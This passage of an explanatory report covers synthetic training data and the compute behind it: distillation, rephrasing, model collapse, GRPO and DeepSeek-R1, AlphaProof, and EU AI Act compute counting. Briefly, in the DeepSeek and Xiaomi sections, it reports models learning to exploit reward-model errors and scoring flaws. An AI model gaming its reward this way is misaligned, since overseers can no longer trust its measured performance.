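AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero stood out for their training compute even among the very large models. Sevilla and colleagues separately analyzed systems that had set a new record for training compute, both with and without these two. With them included, the doubling time after 2015 was one year according to the paper's text, but 8.5 months according to its table. Without them, it was 7.5 months, and the trend line explained 93 percent of the variation instead of 66 percent. Excluding them also raised the number of record-setting systems from seven to nine,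 because some later models had set records only if AlphaGo Zero didn't count.

AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster in OpenAI's chart, where it came at the end, and made later growth look slower in the longer dataset, where it came near the start. Removing it gives a cleaner trend but discards an early case of a company using nearly all of a large training run's compute to make data. Splitting its total into compute for making data and compute for training on it would keep that information.

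Compute for game-playing systems as a whole showed no consistent trend. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of its doubling time was so uncertain that the range included both shrinking compute and very slow growth. They suggest that there were too few systems, that different games may follow different trends, or that researchers had not advanced game-playing as systematically as other fields. Differences in how much play each system generated could have added to the scatter.

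### What counts under EU law

How training compute is counted has legal consequences. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider then has additional duties. Under recital 111, this compute is the cumulative total for all methods meant to make the model more capable before release, including synthetic data generation.

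The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes.

The European Commission's guidelines use two totals for training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the total includes only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider has to estimate a cumulative total, which includes the forward passes that generated any synthetic data the public can't access. Rejected examples count too. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100, because finding the best 10 required generating the others.

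Providers may leave several kinds of compute out of the cumulative total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- evaluations that only measure a model and do nothing to improve it;
- failed experiments in generating data, if the provider discards the results;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

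AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, and its 40-day run used only about a thirtieth of the threshold, but it shows how much the total can depend on these rules. With the games kept private, self-play would count and make up nearly all of the cumulative total. The test games would probably count too, since they helped improve the program. The guidelines allow estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so a provider could leave out the learning and still be well within the margin. If DeepMind had published all the games, a literal reading of the first exemption would exclude the self-play, which is almost all of the total.

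The same exemption can greatly lower a language model's cumulative total. Suppose a company uses a model the size of GPT-3 to generate 300 billion tokens, then trains a model one-tenth as large on them. Generating the text takes about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the smaller model takes about 3.2 × 10²². The smaller model's total is about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP if the text stays private, but only 3.2 × 10²², less than a quarter as much, if the text is public. Neither total includes the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the larger model.

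## When does text written by a model improve the next model?

Ordinary writing has no equivalent of the rules that determine who wins a game of Go, so a language model doesn't improve just by training on more of its own text. It also needs a stronger model, a human-written document, or a check that rejects bad output.

Suppose a model completes the sentence "My pet is a" with "cat" 70 percent of the time and "dog" 30 percent. If it writes 1,000 completions, about 700 will be "cat" and 300 "dog". Training the model on these completions moves its probabilities towards the proportions in the data, but the two already match, so the gradient updates average out to zero. If the sample contains 715 cats, the update makes "cat" slightly more likely, but only by chance. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, compares this in the letter *Building Models That Learn From Themselves* to an algorithm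 that tries to learn from labels it predicted itself. Ng expects better results from text that a model has reworked in several steps, because the final version can be better than anything the model writes directly. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves than its network chose directly.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model. The useful content comes from the teacher, and the student can learn facts and skills that it would otherwise need much more human text to learn.

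Distillation lets a student model benefit from the compute already used to train its teacher. A model the size of GPT-3 can generate a billion tokens with about 1/900 of the compute that GPT-3's training took. A developer can then train a student on those tokens without repeating the teacher's training.

The teacher can also comment on the student's work instead of writing the examples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for a model with 550 billion parameters. The company trained more than ten teachers, each specialised in one area. The student then attempted tasks and the teachers guided it token by token, so they corrected the student's own mistakes.

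*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's text. The student's gains soon levelled off near the teacher's performance, so distillation is most useful to a developer who is behind.

This makes distillation commercially sensitive. In 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had illicitly distilled its models. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites the allegation as an example of how smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold. The allegation comes from a competitor, and even proof that the companies had trained on the output wouldn't show how much of their models' ability came from it. If the allegation is true, the compute the three companies used themselves is only part of the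 compute behind those models.

### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing uses a model to change the form of documents written by people, which supply the facts. A developer prompts the model to rewrite a web page as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a table. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity production in 2019. The rewritten sentence keeps the year, amount and share of solar power but changes the wording. Rewriting can also remove clutter and state more facts per token. The method became popular after the 2024 paper *Rephrasing the Web*, which reported roughly threefold faster training.

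Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured how well each one predicted human-written text it hadn't seen. The web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a model with 7 billion parameters rephrased it. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. Kang and colleagues didn't filter their web text, so some of this gain may come from cleaning that an ordinary filter could do with less compute. Cleaning can't be the whole explanation, because the fully rephrased text was the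 cleanest and didn't do best.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained a larger model for *BeyondWeb* (2025). The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens, 40 percent of them rephrased. It averaged 63.7 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6 percent for a model trained only on web text, and it matched that model after 23.2 billion tokens. However, DatologyAI rephrased better web pages than those in the comparison data, so rephrasing may not explain the whole gain. One of its smaller tests avoids this problem. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5 percent after training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 49.2 percent when the second pass used a rephrased version of those pages.

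These gains could still come from distillation, since the rephrasing model may add knowledge of its own. If that were the main cause, larger rephrasing models should produce better data, and mostly they don't. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion one, but no further gain at 70 billion. DatologyAI saw little improvement above 3 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that 1 billion was enough for most prompts, even when the student, the model trained on the data, had 6.2 billion parameters. A student that large has little knowledge to gain from a model a sixth its size, so most of the benefit probably comes from the web pages and their new form.

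Niklaus and colleagues also compared kinds of rewriting, using student models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens. Web pages rewritten as maths problems, tables, tutorials or lists of common questions were better training data than the best web dataset they tested, but most plain paraphrases were not. Varied text mattered more than correctly formatted, complete text. When rewriting pages as maths problems, Qwen 3 always followed the required format, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, but its text was more varied and trained better students.

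The two studies disagree about how much rephrased text to use. Kang and colleagues recommend about 30 percent, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results between 60 and 80 percent. The difference probably comes in part from what they measured. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary human writing, which favours training on such writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, and much of their rephrased text was written as questions and answers. Their models improved greatly at reading comprehension but did worse on some tests of everyday common sense than models trained on plain web text.

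Rephrasing uses far less compute than self-play. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion rephrased tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 15 percent of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a 6.3-trillion-token dataset that includes those tokens. The estimate leaves out the forward passes for reading the original pages. Including them could roughly double it, but training would still use most of the compute.

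### Writing textbooks from scratch

A model can also write new textbooks or exercises from a short prompt, such as a topic and an intended reader. The content comes from what the model retained from its training data, including any errors. Microsoft's phi models made this approach well known in 2023. According to Tramel, the first had 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, and rivalled models ten times its size on a programming test.

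Textbook-style synthetic text did worse than rephrased text in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks predicted human text notably worse than models trained on web pages. Models trained on a mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

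DatologyAI tested whether synthetic textbooks help simply because they pack more information into each token. It compared Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, with plain summaries of web pages. In each case, good web text made up the other half of the training data. The model trained with summaries scored 46.7 percent and the one trained with Cosmopedia scored 47.1 percent, while a model trained on repeated web text alone scored 45.5 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model with a one-line instruction to summarise therefore provided most of the benefit of Cosmopedia.

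Textbooks are also hard to produce in very large amounts, because somebody has to list everything a model should know. Later phi models included web data again. A web page already supplies a topic and its details, including obscure ones that nobody would think to list.

### Many versions of a small collection

Rephrasing matters most when human text is scarce but compute isn't. A model can train on the same documents several times, but the benefit fades. Research that Yang and colleagues cite found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, but returns diminished rapidly after about 40. Several groups have tested whether training on many different versions of each document works better than repeating the original.

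In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters, starting from only 200 million tokens of web text. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 32 times. Training with these rewrites lowered prediction error on new web text as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have. The gains had nearly stopped growing by 32 versions. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the equivalent to 1.64 times as much real text. The best method reached 1.80 times by splitting each original document into parts and inserting model-written explanations of how each part leads to the next.

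Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained the rewriting model itself. They rewarded it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the student model had not yet learned to predict but that would probably help it. When the student stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model and generated a new batch. They tested students with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each with a tenth of the human text normally recommended for its size. Rewriting the human text made it 3.4 to 5.2 times as valuable for training as repeating it did.

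In both experiments, the rewriting model had already learned from far more text than the student was allowed to see. The faithfulness reward limits how much outside knowledge gets through but can't exclude it. Yang and colleagues closed this gap by training their writer only on the same limited collection as the student. Their method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
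2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give that model documents from the collection and have it write new, related ones.

The student had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens in total. When those were 10 billion tokens of human text repeated 20 times, it answered an average of 47.7 percent of questions correctly. Replacing some of the repeated text with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised this by 2.3 percentage points. Using 200 billion tokens of human text without repetition raised it by 5.5 points, so the gain from synthetic text was 42 percent as large. In a run with a trillion training tokens, it was 48 percent as large.

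This is the best evidence that a model can learn more from a fixed collection without help from a stronger model. The relations between documents were already in the collection, but ordinary training makes little use of them because it treats each document separately. The synthetic text was useful even though 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7 percent in the larger run contained a checkable factual mistake, compared with 1.8 percent of the real ones. The comparison held the number of training tokens equal but did not count the compute used to make the synthetic text. Generating the 75 billion tokens adds about an eighth to the student's training compute, and the model that generated them also had to be trained.

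*It's All Training* (2026) describes the most extreme expansion. The French company Pleias and its academic partners turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers, reasoning and exercises, then trained models on nothing else. One model with 600 million parameters came within 4.7 percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests, but did much worse where broad knowledge of the web mattered. The method was partly distillation, because a leading AI model wrote the examples that taught two smaller models to generate the questions and reasoning, although the articles supplied the facts.

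Evaluations of this dataset, called SYNTH, have produced conflicting results. In Pleias's own tests, a model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained on two collections of human text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions, even after the other models had some extra training in answering questions. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on SYNTH scored 10.0, and one trained on the best web dataset scored 13.8. They trained for far fewer tokens and scored answers differently, by having the model continue a text. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, so its results seem to depend heavily on the form of the test.

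### Generating and then filtering

Developers can add filtering to any of these methods. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 8 wrong, so 87 percent of the accepted answers are right. This improvement depends on the checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and if it accepted both equally often, filtering would only waste compute.

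Outside mathematics and programming, the checker is usually another language model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA translated English documents into twelve languages, mainly Indian ones. A model checks every translation and rewrites those that fail. NVIDIA discards any rewrite that fails a second check, and people review a sample of the translations to improve the process. The translations take their facts from the English documents and their wording from the model's knowledge of the other language.

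Filtering by a model seems to help modestly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA ran one more quality filter over a dataset and removed about 10.6 percent of its tokens, which slightly improved benchmark results. NVIDIA reported larger gains from combining generation with filtering. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it generated new questions based on the training questions in many public datasets, then removed duplicates and badly formed items. Adding these questions to 100 billion tokens of further training raised the score on GPQA, a difficult science test, from 30.8 to 41.9 percent, but barely changed mathematics scores. NVIDIA left out the test questions, but the new questions were written in the style of benchmark questions, so part of the gain may reflect practice with the format.

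### How much training text is synthetic?

Few developers publish a clear figure for how much synthetic text they train on, and the published figures don't all measure the same thing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports one of the largest totals, more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) itemises its model's training data in more detail.

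| Model or dataset | Disclosed amount of synthetic text |
|---|---|
| phi-4 (2024) | About 40% of training tokens |
| Nemotron-CC, a web dataset | 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30% |
| Trinity Large | Over 8 trillion tokens generated for a mix of 20 trillion; no share given |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Filtered and synthetic web text together: 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens, 38% of the last 5 trillion |
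| German and English model | Five kinds of synthetic code: about 3.5% of the mix |
| Pleias's models | 100% |

If all the synthetic text went into Trinity Large's mix, it would make up about 40 percent of the total. NVIDIA's figures include filtered human pages, so they are upper limits for synthetic web text, but its mix also contains other synthetic data. Models can clearly succeed with large shares of synthetic text. Most of this text still depends on human documents, so the figures don't measure how far developers have replaced human writing.

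### Model collapse

In the example with cats and dogs, training on a model's own text changed the model only through random error. Over many rounds of training, these errors add up to what is called model collapse. This can happen even when the model is just a bell curve.

We can draw 100 samples from a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the values spread) and fit a new bell curve using the samples' average and their variance around that average. We then draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and repeat.

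The fitted curve will usually be slightly too narrow, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. With *n* samples, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* each round, which is 1 percent for *n* = 100. After 100 rounds it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 percent of the original. A typical run does worse, ending at about 13 percent, because a few runs in which the curve happened to widen pull up the average. The centre also drifts, and nothing pulls it back.

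In language, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents. A model that reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 documents still has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it. If the fact is missing, a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with language models in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real text. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The decline was minor when the researchers included 10 percent of the original data in every round.

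The bell curve behaves in the same way. If each round uses 90 generated samples and 10 fresh ones from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95 percent of its original value instead of shrinking towards zero. Keeping all the earlier samples and adding 100 new ones each round works even better, and the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for a simple statistical model, whose error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates. Tramel points out that in the *Nature* experiments each generation's text replaced the previous data, which isn't how developers usually train models.

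Keeping human data doesn't guarantee that adding synthetic text will help. Kang and colleagues cite research in which making even 1 percent of the training data synthetic harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own experiments, rephrased text caused no such harm at any scale they tested, but synthetic textbooks often raised the prediction error, as the research on collapse predicts. They trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so their experiments can't show what would happen after many. A developer also has to know which data is human. That is easy with an old archive but harder with new web pages, which may contain text from earlier models.

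The other remedy is to filter each generation's output. In 2024, Feng and colleagues showed in experiments with matrix calculations and news summaries that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse. The filters in Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment had the same effect. Both cases need a verifier that can recognise better examples more reliably than the model produces them.

A filter that removes errors can still reduce variety. Suppose a filter for the bell curve rejects as implausible every value more than two standard deviations from the centre. It removes only about 5 percent of the samples, but the variance falls by about 23 percent in the first round. A language filter that rejects unusual writing could speed up collapse in the same way. Filtering preserves variety only if the verifier accepts rare examples when they are correct and the generator keeps producing them.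 The generator can do this more easily when it starts from many different human documents.

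## How does reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks make data?

In mathematics and programming, a script can do the filtering by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. It makes far fewer mistakes than a language model judging prose. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks uses such a script as a verifier to score the model's own rollouts, which then serve as its training data.

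### One round of training

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. For each question, the model writes a group of rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average and updates the model to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

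The result of this comparison is called the advantage. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, it is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive scores and the six negative ones add up to zero.

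| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard question therefore changes the weights a lot, and so does a single failure on an easy one. If the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from them, because none did better than the rest.

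The advantage applies to the whole rollout. If a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too, and only comparison with many other rollouts can correct this. To keep the model from changing too quickly, GRPO removes the benefit of pushing a rollout's probability far from what it was when the model wrote it, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

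An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward from a partly finished answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's value output predicted the winner. The second network is usually about as large as the model, and its predictions are unreliable for long reasoning because later steps may reverse earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which requires more rollouts per question but no second network.

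### Why the starting model matters

If the model solves a question 1 percent of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent, chance of containing at least one success. The other 92 percent of groups produce no update. At a success rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of groups contain a success, and at 0.1 percent fewer than one in a hundred do. With a success rate of 1 percent, increasing the group size to 64 raises the share of groups with a success to about 47 percent, but takes eight times the compute.

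AlphaGo Zero could learn from its very first games because even two random players can finish a game of Go, and one of them wins. A language model with random weights would do much worse on a mathematics problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would guess even a one-token answer only once in 100,000 attempts on average.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, raises the success rate to a useful level. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. In the supplement to their paper, Guo and colleagues say the model could write plausible solutions because this text included a large amount of mathematics and code. They add that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the starting model may have learned from those indirectly.

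Other developers have measured how pretraining affects reinforcement learning. When Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trained a coding model, lower prediction error at the end of pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to both stages and reaches the same conclusion for a fixed amount of reinforcement learning compute. More pretraining data also made the reward rise faster as that compute increased. According to the formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, but the best amount of pretraining text for a given pretraining budget hardly changes. Pretraining text and the data made by reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, at least over the range the formula covers.

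### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) made this kind of training widely known. It introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent. Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, so each further gain of the same size took several times more compute.

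OpenAI published few details of the method, but DeepSeek published many more, first in January 2025 and then in *Nature* that September. Its cleanest experiment is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without worked solutions to imitate. Guo and colleagues suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy part came from comparing the final answer with the known one, or from running code against tests. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek's questions for training reasoning covered four subjects:

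- 26,000 mathematics problems;
- 17,000 programming tasks;
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions;
- 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by programs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempted solutions per question. The model therefore generated about 5.3 million attempted solutions to about 80,000 questions.

During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. Human participants average 37.8 percent. On a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55 to 90 percent over the whole run. We would expect something like this from the group calculation, since questions the model always solves stop contributing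 to the updates.

The rollouts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Not all of the growth was spontaneous, since one jump in both length and accuracy came when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Researchers dispute whether this kind of training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

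DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek made it from the same base model with conventional fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, the finished product, also learned from worked examples and models of human preferences.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
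| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions on format | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at the kinds of problems the verifier could score, but much worse at almost everything a user would notice in conversation. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. Training on the rollouts reinforced what the verifier rewarded, and the verifier did not score readability.

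A learned reward model can judge prose, but a model trained on its scores tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used no reward models to train R1-Zero, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

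### Rollouts as a dataset

GRPO normally uses a rollout for an update and then discards it, but DeepSeek also kept some when training R1. Its researchers had a partly trained version of the model write several solutions to each of many questions, and they saved the correct ones. This gave them about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.

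The combined dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Creating it took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same examples, a process called distillation. Saved as examples, the output of reinforcement learning can be reused like any collected dataset, so a developer can pay to create it just once.

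R1-Zero's own training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at the same price. That is roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. On that assumption, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP.

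### AlphaProof and a verifier for proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its questions because they are hard to check automatically. A correct final number is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, solves both problems. A proof in Lean is code, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows from the ones before.

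In July 2024, two months before o1, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, which learns to write proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later described how the system works, and it closely resembles AlphaZero. A network with 3 billion parameters takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests next steps, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean computes what remains to be proved after each one.

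AlphaProof needed problems to work on because mathematics, unlike Go, has no starting position from which every other problem follows. Mathematicians had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind's experts translated about 2,500 by hand, and the researchers used these to train a version of Google's Gemini model to translate more. The model turned about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

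Many translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time. Wrong translations could still be useful for training. If a translation leaves out the condition that a number is positive, the result is a different problem, but Lean can still check a proof or disproof of it. The program randomly assigned each attempt the goal of proving or disproving the statement, and a disproof was as useful for training as a proof.

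A scheduling program chose the problems. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it gave more search to problems with recent failures. AlphaProof trained on its proofs and disproofs but not on its failed attempts, as in simple filtering. GRPO would have used the failures to make bad steps less likely. Examples from human-written proofs made up a constant 10 percent of the training batches.

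Making the questions by translation took about 100,000 TPU-days over the project, more than the roughly 80,000 used for learning to answer them in the main reinforcement learning run. Imitating human proofs beforehand took only about 10 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated more training data while attempting each one. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the target together. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

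| Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, added another 15 to 17 percentage points. Most of the data made this way concerned one problem, so the compute used to make it could not be spread over many uses, as the compute used for DeepSeek's dataset could.

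AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, each after two to three days of practice. One was the hardest of the contest, which only five human competitors solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point below the gold-medal threshold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Gemini had proposed hundreds of candidate answers to the problems that required one, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

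### Training runs in 2026

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives unusually full figures for a recent large run. The bigger of its two models has about a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Each training step uses 1,568 questions with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, which is 49 times as many as a step of R1-Zero.

The tasks have also become much longer. The model works as an agent, for instance by editing a software project and running its tests, and an average rollout has 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. One training step therefore uses between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. R1-Zero used at most 34 million per step, the total if every rollout had reached the maximum length.

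Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. During training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

Xiaomi discards groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail, since they contribute nothing to the update. Besides running tests, it uses a separate AI grader that compares the rollouts in a group and gives more credit to better and shorter solutions, so two programs that pass the same tests can get different rewards. This provides more information than a 1 or 0, but it brings back some of the risk that DeepSeek avoided by using only fixed rules. Xiaomi built several layers of defence against rollouts that exploit the scoring.

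### How much of the compute goes into generation?

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a developer trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 percent, of the compute. If a filter keeps one rollout in ten, generation's share rises to 20 / (20 + 6), or about 77 percent. In general, if the model generates *k* rollouts of equal length for every one used in training, generation's share is *k* / (*k* + 3).

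| Rollouts generated for each one used | Share of compute spent on generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

AlphaGo Zero spent about 99.7 percent of its compute generating data, because of its search rather than because it discarded games. A language model would have to discard 999 of every 1,000 rollouts to match that share. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, each token takes one forward pass, and comparing rollouts within a group takes the place of search. Each example takes less compute to generate and is worse than one produced by search, but the method can also learn from failures.

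Difficult questions increase the share of compute that goes to generation. If the model solves each question 1 percent of the time and the developer drops groups without a success, only one in 13 groups of eight attempts is useful, and generation takes about 81 percent of the compute. If the model solved each question about half the time, the developer would discard almost no groups.

These figures exclude the verifier and the reference copy of the model, and they are in FLOP, not money. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that, for the larger model, rollouts took 43.8 percent of the cost, training 43.5 percent and grading 12.7 percent, so making and checking the data took more than half of the budget. Relative to training, the rollouts cost three times what the 25 percent figure implies. This is partly because of discarded groups and partly because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves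 much of a chip's capacity unused, while training processes whole texts at once. If generation ran at a third of training's efficiency, the two would cost the same even with no discards.

Rollouts can run in parallel, as self-play games can, but they vary more in length. One agent may finish a task in minutes while another works for hours. To avoid waiting for the slowest, Xiaomi pauses the unfinished rollouts once enough others have finished to fill a batch. It then updates the weights and resumes the paused rollouts with the new version of the model.

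### How much does a rollout teach?

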